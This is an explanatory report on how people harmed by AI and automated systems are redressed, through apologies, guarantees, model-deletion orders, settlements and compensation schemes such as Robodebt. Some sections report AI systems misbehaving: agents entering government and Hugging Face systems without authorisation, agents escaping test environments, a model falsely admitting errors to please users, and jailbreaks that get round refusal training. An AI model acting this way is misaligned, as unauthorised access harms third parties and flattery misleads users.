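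A likely explanation is that some patients did not know about a mistake until the doctor apologised for it. They could not quote the apology in court but could look for other evidence. This is a failure only if the aim is to reduce claims. Robbennolt (2024), in *Apologies and Law*, notes that apologies can prompt legal action as well as forestall it. For people harmed by software they never knew about, an apology that leads to a valid claim is useful. The best rule for them would protect admissions of fault but not the underlying records, so that a company could apologise freely and still have to disclose its test results.

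### An apology instead of money

The EU Court of Justice has accepted that an apology can sometimes be a person's full compensation. In the case before it, Latvia's consumer protection authority had circulated a video with a character imitating a journalist without his consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU court decides on compensation for unlawful data processing*. Härting's *ECJ apology as compensation for damages* reports that the video stayed online after he objected. A Latvian appeal court found that the authority had used his personal data unlawfully and ordered it to apologise, but awarded him no money.

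In October 2024, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Patērētāju tiesību aizsardzības centrs* (2024), Case C-507/23, the judges held that this could be enough under Article 82 of the GDPR. There are several limits:

- The apology can compensate only for non-material damage, such as distress or a damaged reputation. Lost wages still have to be paid in money.
- It has to compensate the person in full.
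- The organisation's good intentions cannot justify awarding less than the damage suffered.
- National courts must respect two general principles of EU law, as datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, points out. They cannot treat a GDPR claim worse than a similar domestic claim, or make the right to compensation practically useless.

The law firm Arthur Cox's *Summary of 2024's key CJEU data protection judgments* (2025) describes a further condition for an apology to suffice, that it must be impossible to restore the situation before the damage. But the English wording quoted in Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 119* introduces this with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so it seems to be an example of when an apology might suffice, not a requirement. The main condition is that the apology fully compensates for the damage, and a judge has to assess that without any price as a guide.

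The obvious objection to ordering an apology instead of damages is that it costs the defendant little. Suppose a company leaks the personal data of 100,000 people, none of whom loses money. At the German Federal Court's suggested €100 each, it would owe €10 million. An apology on its website would cost almost nothing, leaving it no financial reason to prevent the next leak apart from a possible fine. The Uber evidence also suggests that the apology would do little for most of the people who read it. It is also uncomfortable for a court to tell a claimant who asked for money that he must be satisfied with words, especially words the court ordered the defendant to say.

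The ruling makes more sense when the harm is to someone's reputation. The journalist's complaint was that people might believe he had taken part in the campaign. A correction and apology on the websites that carried the video could reach those viewers, unlike a €100 payment to him. The same applies to someone whom software has falsely labelled a fraudster, if the agency sends its apology to everyone who was told about the label. An apology would be a poor remedy for months of anxiety, because telling other people the truth does not undo it. Courts could prevent apologies from becoming a way to pay less compensation by asking who needs to hear the apology and whether it will reach them.

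The Court has since limited which non-monetary remedies can replace money. In C-655/23 (2025), it ruled that an injunction against repeating a breach cannot reduce the compensation, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR*. An injunction protects the person in future, while compensation, in whatever form, is for damage already done.

### Apologies from AI systems

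Chatbots often apologise for wrong answers, misunderstood requests and lost bookings. Harland and colleagues, who reviewed studies published between 2020 and 2023, argue that a good apology from a machine can calm an annoyed user, show what the system misunderstood and help the user judge how far to rely on it. People tend to apply social habits to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine. But the benefits have been uneven. In one early study described in the review, an apology restored a robot's likeability much better than its apparent intelligence.

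The content of an apology also matters. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues asked 162 people to compare chatbot apologies for biased answers, invented facts and ordinary errors. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake to a stock phrase. For biased answers, they favoured one that recognised how the answer might have made the user feel. Apologies become less effective when repeated, as they did with Uber. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that kept making mistakes, and reported that none of the apologies, promises, explanations or denials they tested fully restored its trustworthiness.

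Restoring trust is not always desirable. If a medical chatbot has just given a wrong dose, its user should trust it less, but a warm apology could persuade her to rely on it again before anyone has fixed the fault.

These studies treat an apology as a way of keeping people willing to use a product. Redress requires more, and the case against AI apologies as a form of redress is strong. Accepting responsibility means being answerable for what comes next: paying compensation, changing the practice, facing a regulator or losing a job. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I take full responsibility", but it cannot pay compensation and has no authority over its own training. Its promise not to repeat the mistake is also usually empty, unless the developer changes the model or the system stores the correction.

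An AI apology may not be evidence of a mistake. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that an early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted an error on 98% of questions when a user challenged its correct answer. In the terms of Halperin and colleagues' model, an apology made whether or not anything went wrong carries no information.

A chatbot speaks for the company that deploys it in some respects, much as a call-centre worker does. The tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told him, so a customer might one day rely on a chatbot's admission of fault in the same way. But a call-centre worker who apologises for a wrongful fraud accusation cannot reopen the file or decide that the agency was wrong. Her apology, like a chatbot's, becomes redress when someone with that authority adopts it and acts on it.

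Software can still help with the writing. An agency that owes 23,000 families an apology could have an AI model draft letters with the dates and amounts from each file, provided an official checks the facts, signs the letters and answers the replies. Some recipients will mind even then. In February 2023, administrators at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College used ChatGPT to write to students after a shooting at another university, and said so at the foot of the email. Students were offended that nobody had taken the trouble to write it, and a dean apologised. Most people would not care who wrote an apology for a lost booking, but someone whose home or good name is at stake may reasonably want a responsible person to spend an hour on it.

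## Guarantees of non-repetition

An apology often comes with a promise that the same thing will not happen again. A guarantee of non-repetition is meant to ensure that the promise is kept. It can seem an odd form of redress because it affects only what happens after the harm.

A guarantee of non-repetition can still help the person who suffered the harm. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a man in a security video. At first Williams wanted only an apology and a policy change so that nobody else would go through the same thing, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The change could also protect Williams himself, because his photo was still on file and a similar search could match him again. Compensation for the arrest would not prevent that.

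The mother whose child benefit HMRC stopped is in a similar position, because her payments will depend on the same data checks until her children grow up. A rejected job applicant who never applies to that employer again gains much less from a repaired hiring tool.

### From a promise to withdrawal

The table lists six measures, roughly from weakest to strongest, using a police face-recognition tool as an example.

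| Measure | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The police chief says officers will take more care | Nobody can tell whether they do |
| Changed policy | New rules forbid arrests based only on a match | Officers ignore the rules, or a later chief repeals them |
| Redesigned system | The software rejects blurred images | The new version makes different mistakes |
| Outside monitoring | An independent auditor reviews the matches every quarter | The auditor finds a problem and the police do nothing |
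| Court order | A judge can penalise the police for breaking the rules | The order expires or covers the wrong thing |
| Withdrawal | The police stop using face recognition | They buy a similar tool a few years later |

The further down the table a measure is, the less the harmed person depends on the organisation's goodwill. The ranking is only rough, since a court order to follow a weak policy may prevent less harm than a good redesign. Withdrawal is the only measure that ends a system's errors completely, and it was what Williams wanted most. But it also gives up whatever good the system did, and the older method may be no better, since eyewitnesses also pick out the wrong person.

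### Detroit, Meta and Rite Aid

Three American cases combine these measures in different ways.

| | Detroit police | Meta | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged harm | A wrongful arrest | Housing adverts delivered unequally by sex and race | False accusations of shoplifting |
| Main requirement | Independent evidence before an arrest | Numerical limits on unequal delivery | No face recognition for surveillance |
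| Duration | Four years, to June 2028 | Four years, to June 2026 | Five years |
| Who checks | The police department's own Civil Rights Division, for past cases | Guidehouse, a consultancy | The chief executive, who certifies compliance every year |
| Money | $300,000 to Williams | $115,054 to the government | None |

#### Williams and the Detroit police

Detroit had no policy on face recognition when its police ran the search that led them to Williams, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, helped him sue. He settled in June 2024, and the city agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the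 city did not admit liability.

The most important new rule is that police cannot arrest someone because of a face-recognition match, even if a witness also picks that person out of a line-up. The line-up is not independent evidence, because the software searches for people who resemble the suspect and a witness may well choose the same lookalike. In Williams's case, a security contractor who had only watched the video picked him out. Detroit's police now need other reliable evidence, such as phone records or DNA, and can show photo line-ups only to eyewitnesses.

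Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match before detectives can use it as a lead. Their report has to list anything that makes the image less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. Police can use the software only to investigate violent crimes and serious home invasions, which would rule out a shoplifting case like the one against Williams. Officers who break the rules face dismissal.

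The settlement also required the department's Civil Rights Division to review, within 180 days, every arrest and warrant that followed a face-recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. If the division found one that no independent evidence supported, the department had to tell the prosecutor. The ACLU (2024) notes that prosecutors could then pass this information to defence lawyers, so the audit could help other people whom the police had wrongly accused. But the department was checking its own work, and the audit clause requires a written log but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

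Until June 2028, the police cannot weaken these protections, and Williams can ask the court to enforce them. After that, the department can propose looser rules to its civilian oversight board. Officers could also follow every step and still arrest the wrong person, and the settlement sets no target for results, such as a limit on the number of wrongful arrests.

#### Meta's housing adverts

Meta's settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice sets numerical targets. The department sued the company in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex when choosing who saw housing adverts. A landlord might ask to reach everyone in a city, but the algorithm could then show the advert mostly to one group. Meta settled at once, stopped using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and agreed to build a new delivery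 system for housing adverts.

The new system compares the people who have seen an advert so far with everyone eligible to see it. It then adjusts how strongly the advert competes for space on different users' screens to make the two groups more alike. Suppose women make up half the people eligible to see an advert for a flat. If they are 65% of those who have seen it, the difference is 15 percentage points, which is over the limit of ten.

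The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes targets for most of Meta's housing adverts. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it within 10% for 91.7% of these adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Out of 100,000 such adverts, up to 8,300 could therefore exceed the 10% limit for sex and up to 19,000 for race or ethnicity. The targets measure who sees an advert, not who gets a home, but they gave the government, Meta and the court the same definition of success.

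The government and Meta jointly chose Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, and Meta had to give it any information it needed to verify the figures. The court could settle disputes about access to that information. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The National Association of Realtors reported that Meta also planned to use the system for credit and job adverts. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still forbids discrimination after that date, but it does not set the 10% limit or require an outside reviewer.

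People who never saw an advert because of their race or sex received none of the $115,054 penalty, the maximum the law allowed. They would also struggle to claim compensation, since few people know which adverts an algorithm did not show them. When harm is spread this widely, improving the system may be the only redress that reaches most of the people affected.

#### Rite Aid's face-recognition ban

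The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, took a stricter approach to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that between 2012 and 2020 the chain's face-recognition system had falsely matched customers with suspected shoplifters thousands of times, and that staff had followed customers around shops, searched them or accused them of theft in front of their families. The FTC also said false matches were more likely at shops in mostly Black and Asian areas.

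Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. If it later used a similar system, it would have to tell customers when it added them to the database or acted against them because of a match. It would also have to answer their complaints in writing and switch the system off if it could not control the risks. These duties respond to the alleged failures more directly than the ban does, because Rite Aid had discouraged staff from telling customers about the system.

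Rite Aid denied wrongdoing and said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. If so, the ban only prevented the company from using the software again. Customers whom staff had falsely accused received no money. Retail Dive quotes an FTC spokesperson as saying that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining such payments.

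The Rite Aid case also shows how little an order can achieve if nobody checks compliance closely. The FTC accused the company of breaking a 2010 data security order, for example by assessing many of its suppliers orally and keeping no records. The remedy was another order, this one requiring independent assessments of its data security. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings when it settled, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, so it will have no customers to protect for most of the five-year ban. The ban also never covered the firms that had helped build its database.

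### Orders to delete a model

The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and the models and algorithms derived from them, according to Inside Privacy. Deleting only the images would have let Rite Aid keep what it had gained from them, because the changes that training makes to a model's weights remain after the images are gone.

The legal reason for ordering a company to delete an AI model is that it should not keep a product it built by breaking the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed using some of its users' photos, as well as the data. Everalbum had let users believe face recognition would stay off unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them.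 In the EU, the European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that a regulator can order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, in some cases, the whole model.

A deletion order first defines the data it covers and everything derived from that data. The company then has to trace which models it trained on the data, delete them by a deadline (90 days for Everalbum), tell its suppliers to do the same and confirm in writing that it has finished. Tracing is the weak point, because a company without good training records may not know which models are affected, and the regulator usually depends on the same records. Nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights.

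#### Removing data without retraining

Deleting a whole model because of a few unlawful photographs can seem excessive, so developers would like to remove only the influence of those photographs. This is difficult because each photograph slightly changes many of the model's weights, and later training changes the same weights again. The only sure method is to retrain the model from the start without the photographs, which may take days for a small face-matching model but months and a great deal of money for a large language model.

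Researchers have tried cheaper methods, which train the finished model a little more so that it stops producing the unwanted material, but the results can be fragile. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang et al., 2024) found that some methods left 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in place. The figure rose to 83% when the models were compressed by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way of saving memory. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Jakub Łucki et al., 2024) showed that training a model on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the dangerous knowledge that one leading method had apparently removed.

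A model that no longer reveals certain data may still contain information from it. A regulator should not accept a few answers that omit the data as proof of deletion, especially if other people can compress or retrain the model, which may bring the information back. When full retraining would cost too much, a reasonable compromise is to restrict the current model and require the company to leave the data out of the next one. The order would also have to bar the company from training the new model on the old one's output, which could contain the same information.

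#### Restitution, prevention or punishment?

A deletion order can provide limited restitution, prevent further harm and take away what a company gained unlawfully. If a company unlawfully obtained a tenth of the photographs used to train a face-recognition model, the order gives the people in those photographs some control over their data again. The company can no longer use that model to identify them, and it loses what it gained from their photographs.

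The severity of the order depends on the cost of retraining. If the company can train a clean model for €1 million, it loses €1 million and some time. If it cannot afford to retrain, it loses the whole €5 million, even though 90% of its photographs were lawful. Its conduct is the same in both cases, so the extra €4 million does not reflect how badly it behaved.

Prevention is the best justification for these orders. It explains why a company should delete a model it could still use or sell, and why it should be free to build another from lawful data. A regulator that also wants to punish the company should impose a fine, which it can match to the seriousness of the wrong. The people in the photographs may still need compensation.

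### Why a model is harder to guarantee than a machine part

When a car's brake hose bursts, engineers can measure the pressure at which it fails, design a stronger one and test a sample. Every hose of the new design should behave in nearly the same way, and drivers use it in only a few ways. But people can ask an AI model almost anything, and small differences in wording may change what it does. California's attorney general alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably".

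A fix can work on the cases that prompted it and fail on others. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, examined models trained to refuse harmful requests. The models refused many requests in ordinary English but answered some of them when they were written in a simple text encoding. The training had taught the models to refuse requests in a familiar form, but they could understand the same requests in other forms.

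Updates can also undo earlier behaviour. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) reports that the March version of GPT-4 correctly judged whether numbers were prime 84% of the time, while the June version was right on 51% of the same questions. A guarantee based on tests of the March version would have been out of date within three months.

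Developers also replace whole models quickly, so a developer can keep a promise about one named model and still protect hardly anyone. One incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting on the conduct of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even if the model never changes. Suppose an AI agent takes an unauthorised action in one task out of 1,000. It would still have about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of passing 1,000 independent tests, and it would take about 3,000 tests to bring that chance down to 5%. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million tasks, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests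 would have to resemble what customers actually ask for.

### What a checkable guarantee contains

No honest developer can promise that a model will never fail, but it can promise a maximum failure rate and let somebody else measure it. For the hiring tool that rejected a woman over a gap in her CV, the employer could offer this:

"Until the end of 2028, our tool will reach the same decision on at least 98% of CVs whether or not they show a career break. An outside auditor will test it on 5,000 new pairs of CVs every quarter, and again before we use any new version. If it fails, we will switch it off within a day, and a recruiter will reconsider everyone it has rejected since it last passed."

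The 2% limit gives everyone the same measure of failure. Each test has to use new pairs of CVs, because the vendor could otherwise train the tool to pass on the old ones. Every new version has to be tested because it may replace one that passed. The auditor needs access to the real system and must not depend on the employer for future work, so a regulator or the applicants' representatives should have a say in choosing the auditor.

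The consequence should start automatically and help the people who were harmed. Reconsidering the rejections burdens the employer, as a penalty would, but also gives applicants another chance.

By these standards, Meta's settlement was the best of the three. It had numerical targets, a test on real adverts, an outside reviewer and a court to enforce it, although the protection had an end date. Detroit's agreement also has a court to enforce it, but no measure of wrongful arrests. While Rite Aid's ban lasted, it could be checked without measuring a failure rate, because any use of face recognition for surveillance would break it. The main advantage of withdrawal for the person relying on a guarantee is that it is much easier to find out whether a shop uses a tool than whether the tool works well.

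### The 2026 agent incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their agents' unauthorised actions in 2026 mostly with notice, help and promises.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company notified the agencies whose websites were involved and briefed the White House. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons for secrecy, but the public then has to trust the company's assessment of the harm. An outside reviewer who could see the details in confidence would largely solve this problem.

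Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This form of withdrawal is a strong measure while it lasts, because a properly isolated agent cannot reach other people's websites. But Anthropic imposed the suspension on itself and can lift it. It covers only evaluations, although some of the reported incidents happened during other internal use. Offline tests may also reveal less about how an agent will behave once customers connect it to the internet.

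Earlier incidents had already led to other changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and monitoring, new practices for outside firms that run the company's tests, and a planned independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic found another incident while preparing for that review. It had already searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents. While gathering records for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A company's count of its own failures depends on how thoroughly it searches, and having to show the evidence to an outsider led Anthropic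 to search further.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agents reached individual patients' records during the Medicare breach in Australia, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). By that account, the main parties needing redress were the four Australian agencies whose websites the agents entered and the taxpayers who fund them.

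Tilo reports that OpenAI offered technical assistance and credits from a $1 billion cyber-defence fund, in addition to its apology and dedicated support for the agencies. The government set up its own team to investigate the breach and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Credits for AI tools could help Australia protect itself, but they are not compensation and do not cover the staff time that this work takes.

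According to Lexie White, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon told Australia's parliament that the company had made incident reporting immediate and was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for agents found capable of unauthorised actions. The table shows whether the main promises by both companies meet the test of a checkable guarantee.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | What is missing |
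|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no live internet access in internal evaluations | Network records, if Anthropic shares them | An end date or condition for lifting it, and a penalty for breaking it |
| OpenAI: immediate reporting | How long each known report took | A deadline in hours, and a way to find unreported incidents |
| OpenAI: immediate intervention | Very little without access to internal records | A measured response time and an auditor |
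| OpenAI: a taskforce with independent Australian experts | Who sits on it and what it recommends | A duty on OpenAI to follow its recommendations |

The reporting promise also depends on what OpenAI counts as an incident. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about the access to its website, but said the case fell below its threshold for disclosure. If the company sets the threshold, it can keep its promise and still leave some affected organisations uninformed. Australia's government was expected to require reporting of rogue AI agents and to give its cyber intelligence agency a role. A law could set the threshold and the deadline, and penalise companies that miss the deadline.

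### What California wants from OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unlawful danger to the community. He is asking the court to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

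| Relief sought | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Abatement | Require OpenAI to remove the danger, possibly at its own expense |
| Injunction | Forbid unlawful practices or require safer ones |
| Civil penalties | Make OpenAI pay the public authorities for breaking the law |
| Surrender of profits | Take away what it earned from the practices |

Abatement can be expensive. In an earlier California case, three companies that had made or promoted lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards dealing with the hazard it left in homes. Civil penalties might matter less, because the state's unfair competition law caps them at $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, though it would be far higher if each misled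 customer counted as a violation.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The objection is partly fair, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, and an escaped agent of theirs would be just as dangerous to the public. But the objection does not show that OpenAI's own safeguards are now good enough. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all its known incidents. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether incidents are becoming rarer.

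If California wins, the injunction will need specific terms, because an order to test models "safely" would leave the parties arguing over what that means after the next incident. A better order, modeled on the Meta settlement, would limit how often agents may leave the test environment, appoint a reviewer whom both sides accept, and let a judge demand the records. It could also require OpenAI to stop the affected tests whenever it exceeds the limit. The injunction would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to recover its losses through its own claim or an agreement with OpenAI.

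## What harmed people have received in practice

A right to redress may help only a few of the people it was meant for, or help them years late. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of harms and controversies involving AI and automation. Volunteers maintain the repository, largely from news reports.

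### What followed 1,060 incidents

The researchers included every complete entry submitted before December 2024. They identified ten types of response from a sample of 200 incidents, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to record which responses had occurred in each incident and who had made them, based on the incident's summary and linked articles. One incident can appear in several rows of the table.

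| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Start of legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Penalty, such as a fine, criminal charge or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
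| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The statements in the top row include denials and excuses as well as apologies. One of these statements is Tesla's release of vehicle logs suggesting that a driver had caused a crash. The share of incidents that led to a real apology must therefore be below 51%, but the study does not report it.

Xiao and colleagues also report that 15% of incidents led to a "remedy", a category that includes penalties as well as compensation. The people harmed received money or other material help in only 6% of incidents. In one of these, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational damage caused by its autocomplete suggestions.

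In a check against human coding of 200 incidents, the model correctly identified the responses 87% of the time and who had made them 79% of the time. These errors matter most for rare responses. If the model wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the roughly 1,000 incidents without any, about 30 of the 65 compensation cases it recorded would be false.

Relying on news reports biases the findings in both directions. Journalists favour dramatic cases, in which companies are under more pressure to respond, so redress may be rarer for harm in general. But journalists seldom hear about private refunds or confidential settlements, which makes compensation look rarer than it is. Some cases were also unfinished. The study counts Megan Garcia's claim against Character.AI as a lawsuit, but the parties settled in 2026. An unpublicised loan refusal by a credit model will probably not appear in the repository.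 The 6% figure is a share of publicised incidents, so a harmed person's chance of compensation could be much higher or lower.

Counting incidents also gives a small case the same weight as a huge one. A single government system can harm more people than hundreds of the repository's other incidents combined, and the largest redress schemes have followed failures of such systems.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to claim back benefits it believed it had overpaid. Justice Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

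#### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office's income records covered longer periods, so the software averaged the income over those periods and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule), the software would calculate that she had been overpaid by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The government would claim back A$5,525, although she owed nothing.

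The government then asked her to explain the difference. If she could not, perhaps because she no longer had her old payslips, the government used the assumed income to calculate a debt. Officials could take the money from her future benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the warning and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it.

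#### Refunds, an apology and a small settlement

The Federal Court declared one of these debts unlawful in November 2019, and the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone. In May 2020 it promised refunds. It already knew whom it had taken money from and how much, so most people did not have to prove anything to get a refund.

Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in parliament in June 2020 for "any hurt or harm" in the way the government had dealt with the issue. The word "any" left open whether there had been harm, and he did not say that the government had ignored legal warnings. Morrison had agreed to the scheme's development in 2015, as social services minister.

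The government settled a class action in November 2020 without admitting liability. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) put the settlement at A$1.2 billion in its headline, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. The additional compensation was about A$112 million, or roughly A$290 for each person who had paid. Three years of simple interest at 5% on A$751 million would come to about the same amount. The compensation therefore did little more than pay people for the time they had been without their money, and left almost nothing for distress, illness or a lost home.

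#### The Royal Commission

A new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022. In its July 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to LSJ's *Historic 475m robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*. The Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, almost three years before it ended. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

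The Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the approval of the earlier settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation. Justice Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

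The new compensation is more than four times the old. The public inquiry, normally a form of satisfaction, also produced the evidence for a larger payment. It helped that the claimants could reopen their case, which people who sign away all future claims in a confidential settlement normally cannot do when new documents appear.

In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral", a much plainer acknowledgement than Morrison's. But she also attributed the harm to "the former Liberal government". Someone the State wrongly sent a debt notice to might prefer to hear the State accept responsibility, whichever party was in power.

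#### Who gets what

The 2026 settlement divides people according to what the government did to them.

| What happened | What the person can choose |
|---|---|
| The government took money for a debt based wholly on averaging, or took more than a later recalculation justified | A$1,750 without further proof, or an individual assessment |
| The government raised a debt by averaging but took nothing, or took no more than the recalculated debt | A$1,000 with proof of some loss, or an individual assessment |
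| The person got a notice, but officials based the debt on income details the person then supplied | Nothing |
| Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close, and the person developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result | An individual assessment only |

An individual assessment can cover financial losses, up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, up to A$20,000 for other non-financial harm, and uncapped aggravated damages. Two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices spoke at the approval hearing. Justice Beach said no sum could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

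Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered. Dividing A$475 million among them gives an average of A$3,800, or about A$3,520 after the litigation funder's commission and some smaller costs.

Few people will receive exactly that amount. Most registrants seem likely to choose a fixed payment, and any money left over goes back to the government. If 100,000 people took A$1,750 each, they would receive A$175 million in total. The remaining 25,000 could then average up to about A$10,600 each, but only if their proven losses were that high.

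On 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* still described all these payments as future ones. The agency expected the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. A person whose debt notice arrived in 2016 could wait 12 years for full compensation.

The robodebt compensation payments will be exempt from tax and income testing, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed the bill for these exemptions in September. But people on benefits still have to tell Services Australia if their savings change, so a large payment left in the bank might affect their benefits.

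#### The funder's share

Omni Bridgeway, the litigation funder behind the reopened case, asked for 15% of the compensation, or A$71.25 million, which was about 12 times the roughly A$5.9 million it had spent or committed. Justice Beach allowed A$35 million, about six times its outlay.

Omni Bridgeway, which funded the Robodebt class action, argued that nobody else would have paid for the case and that a judge should not play down a funder's risk after a case succeeds. Justice Beach accepted that people might have received nothing more without the company's money. He still cut its commission, because it could have withdrawn after the attempt to reopen the old settlement and had spent much of its money after the government agreed to pay. The cut seems fair, since most of the people whose compensation would pay the commission had never signed a contract with the company. Omni Bridgeway has appealed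 (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). If it won the full amount, the compensation fund would lose another A$36.25 million, mostly affecting people seeking individual assessments.

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Garbutt-Young puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Justice Beach warned that generative AI will increase such risks and said ministers must understand the automated systems they impose on the public.

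### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. Over more than a decade, its tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that many could not afford.

#### A risk score and an all-or-nothing rule

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had produced the scores. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the State rather than going to the people harmed.

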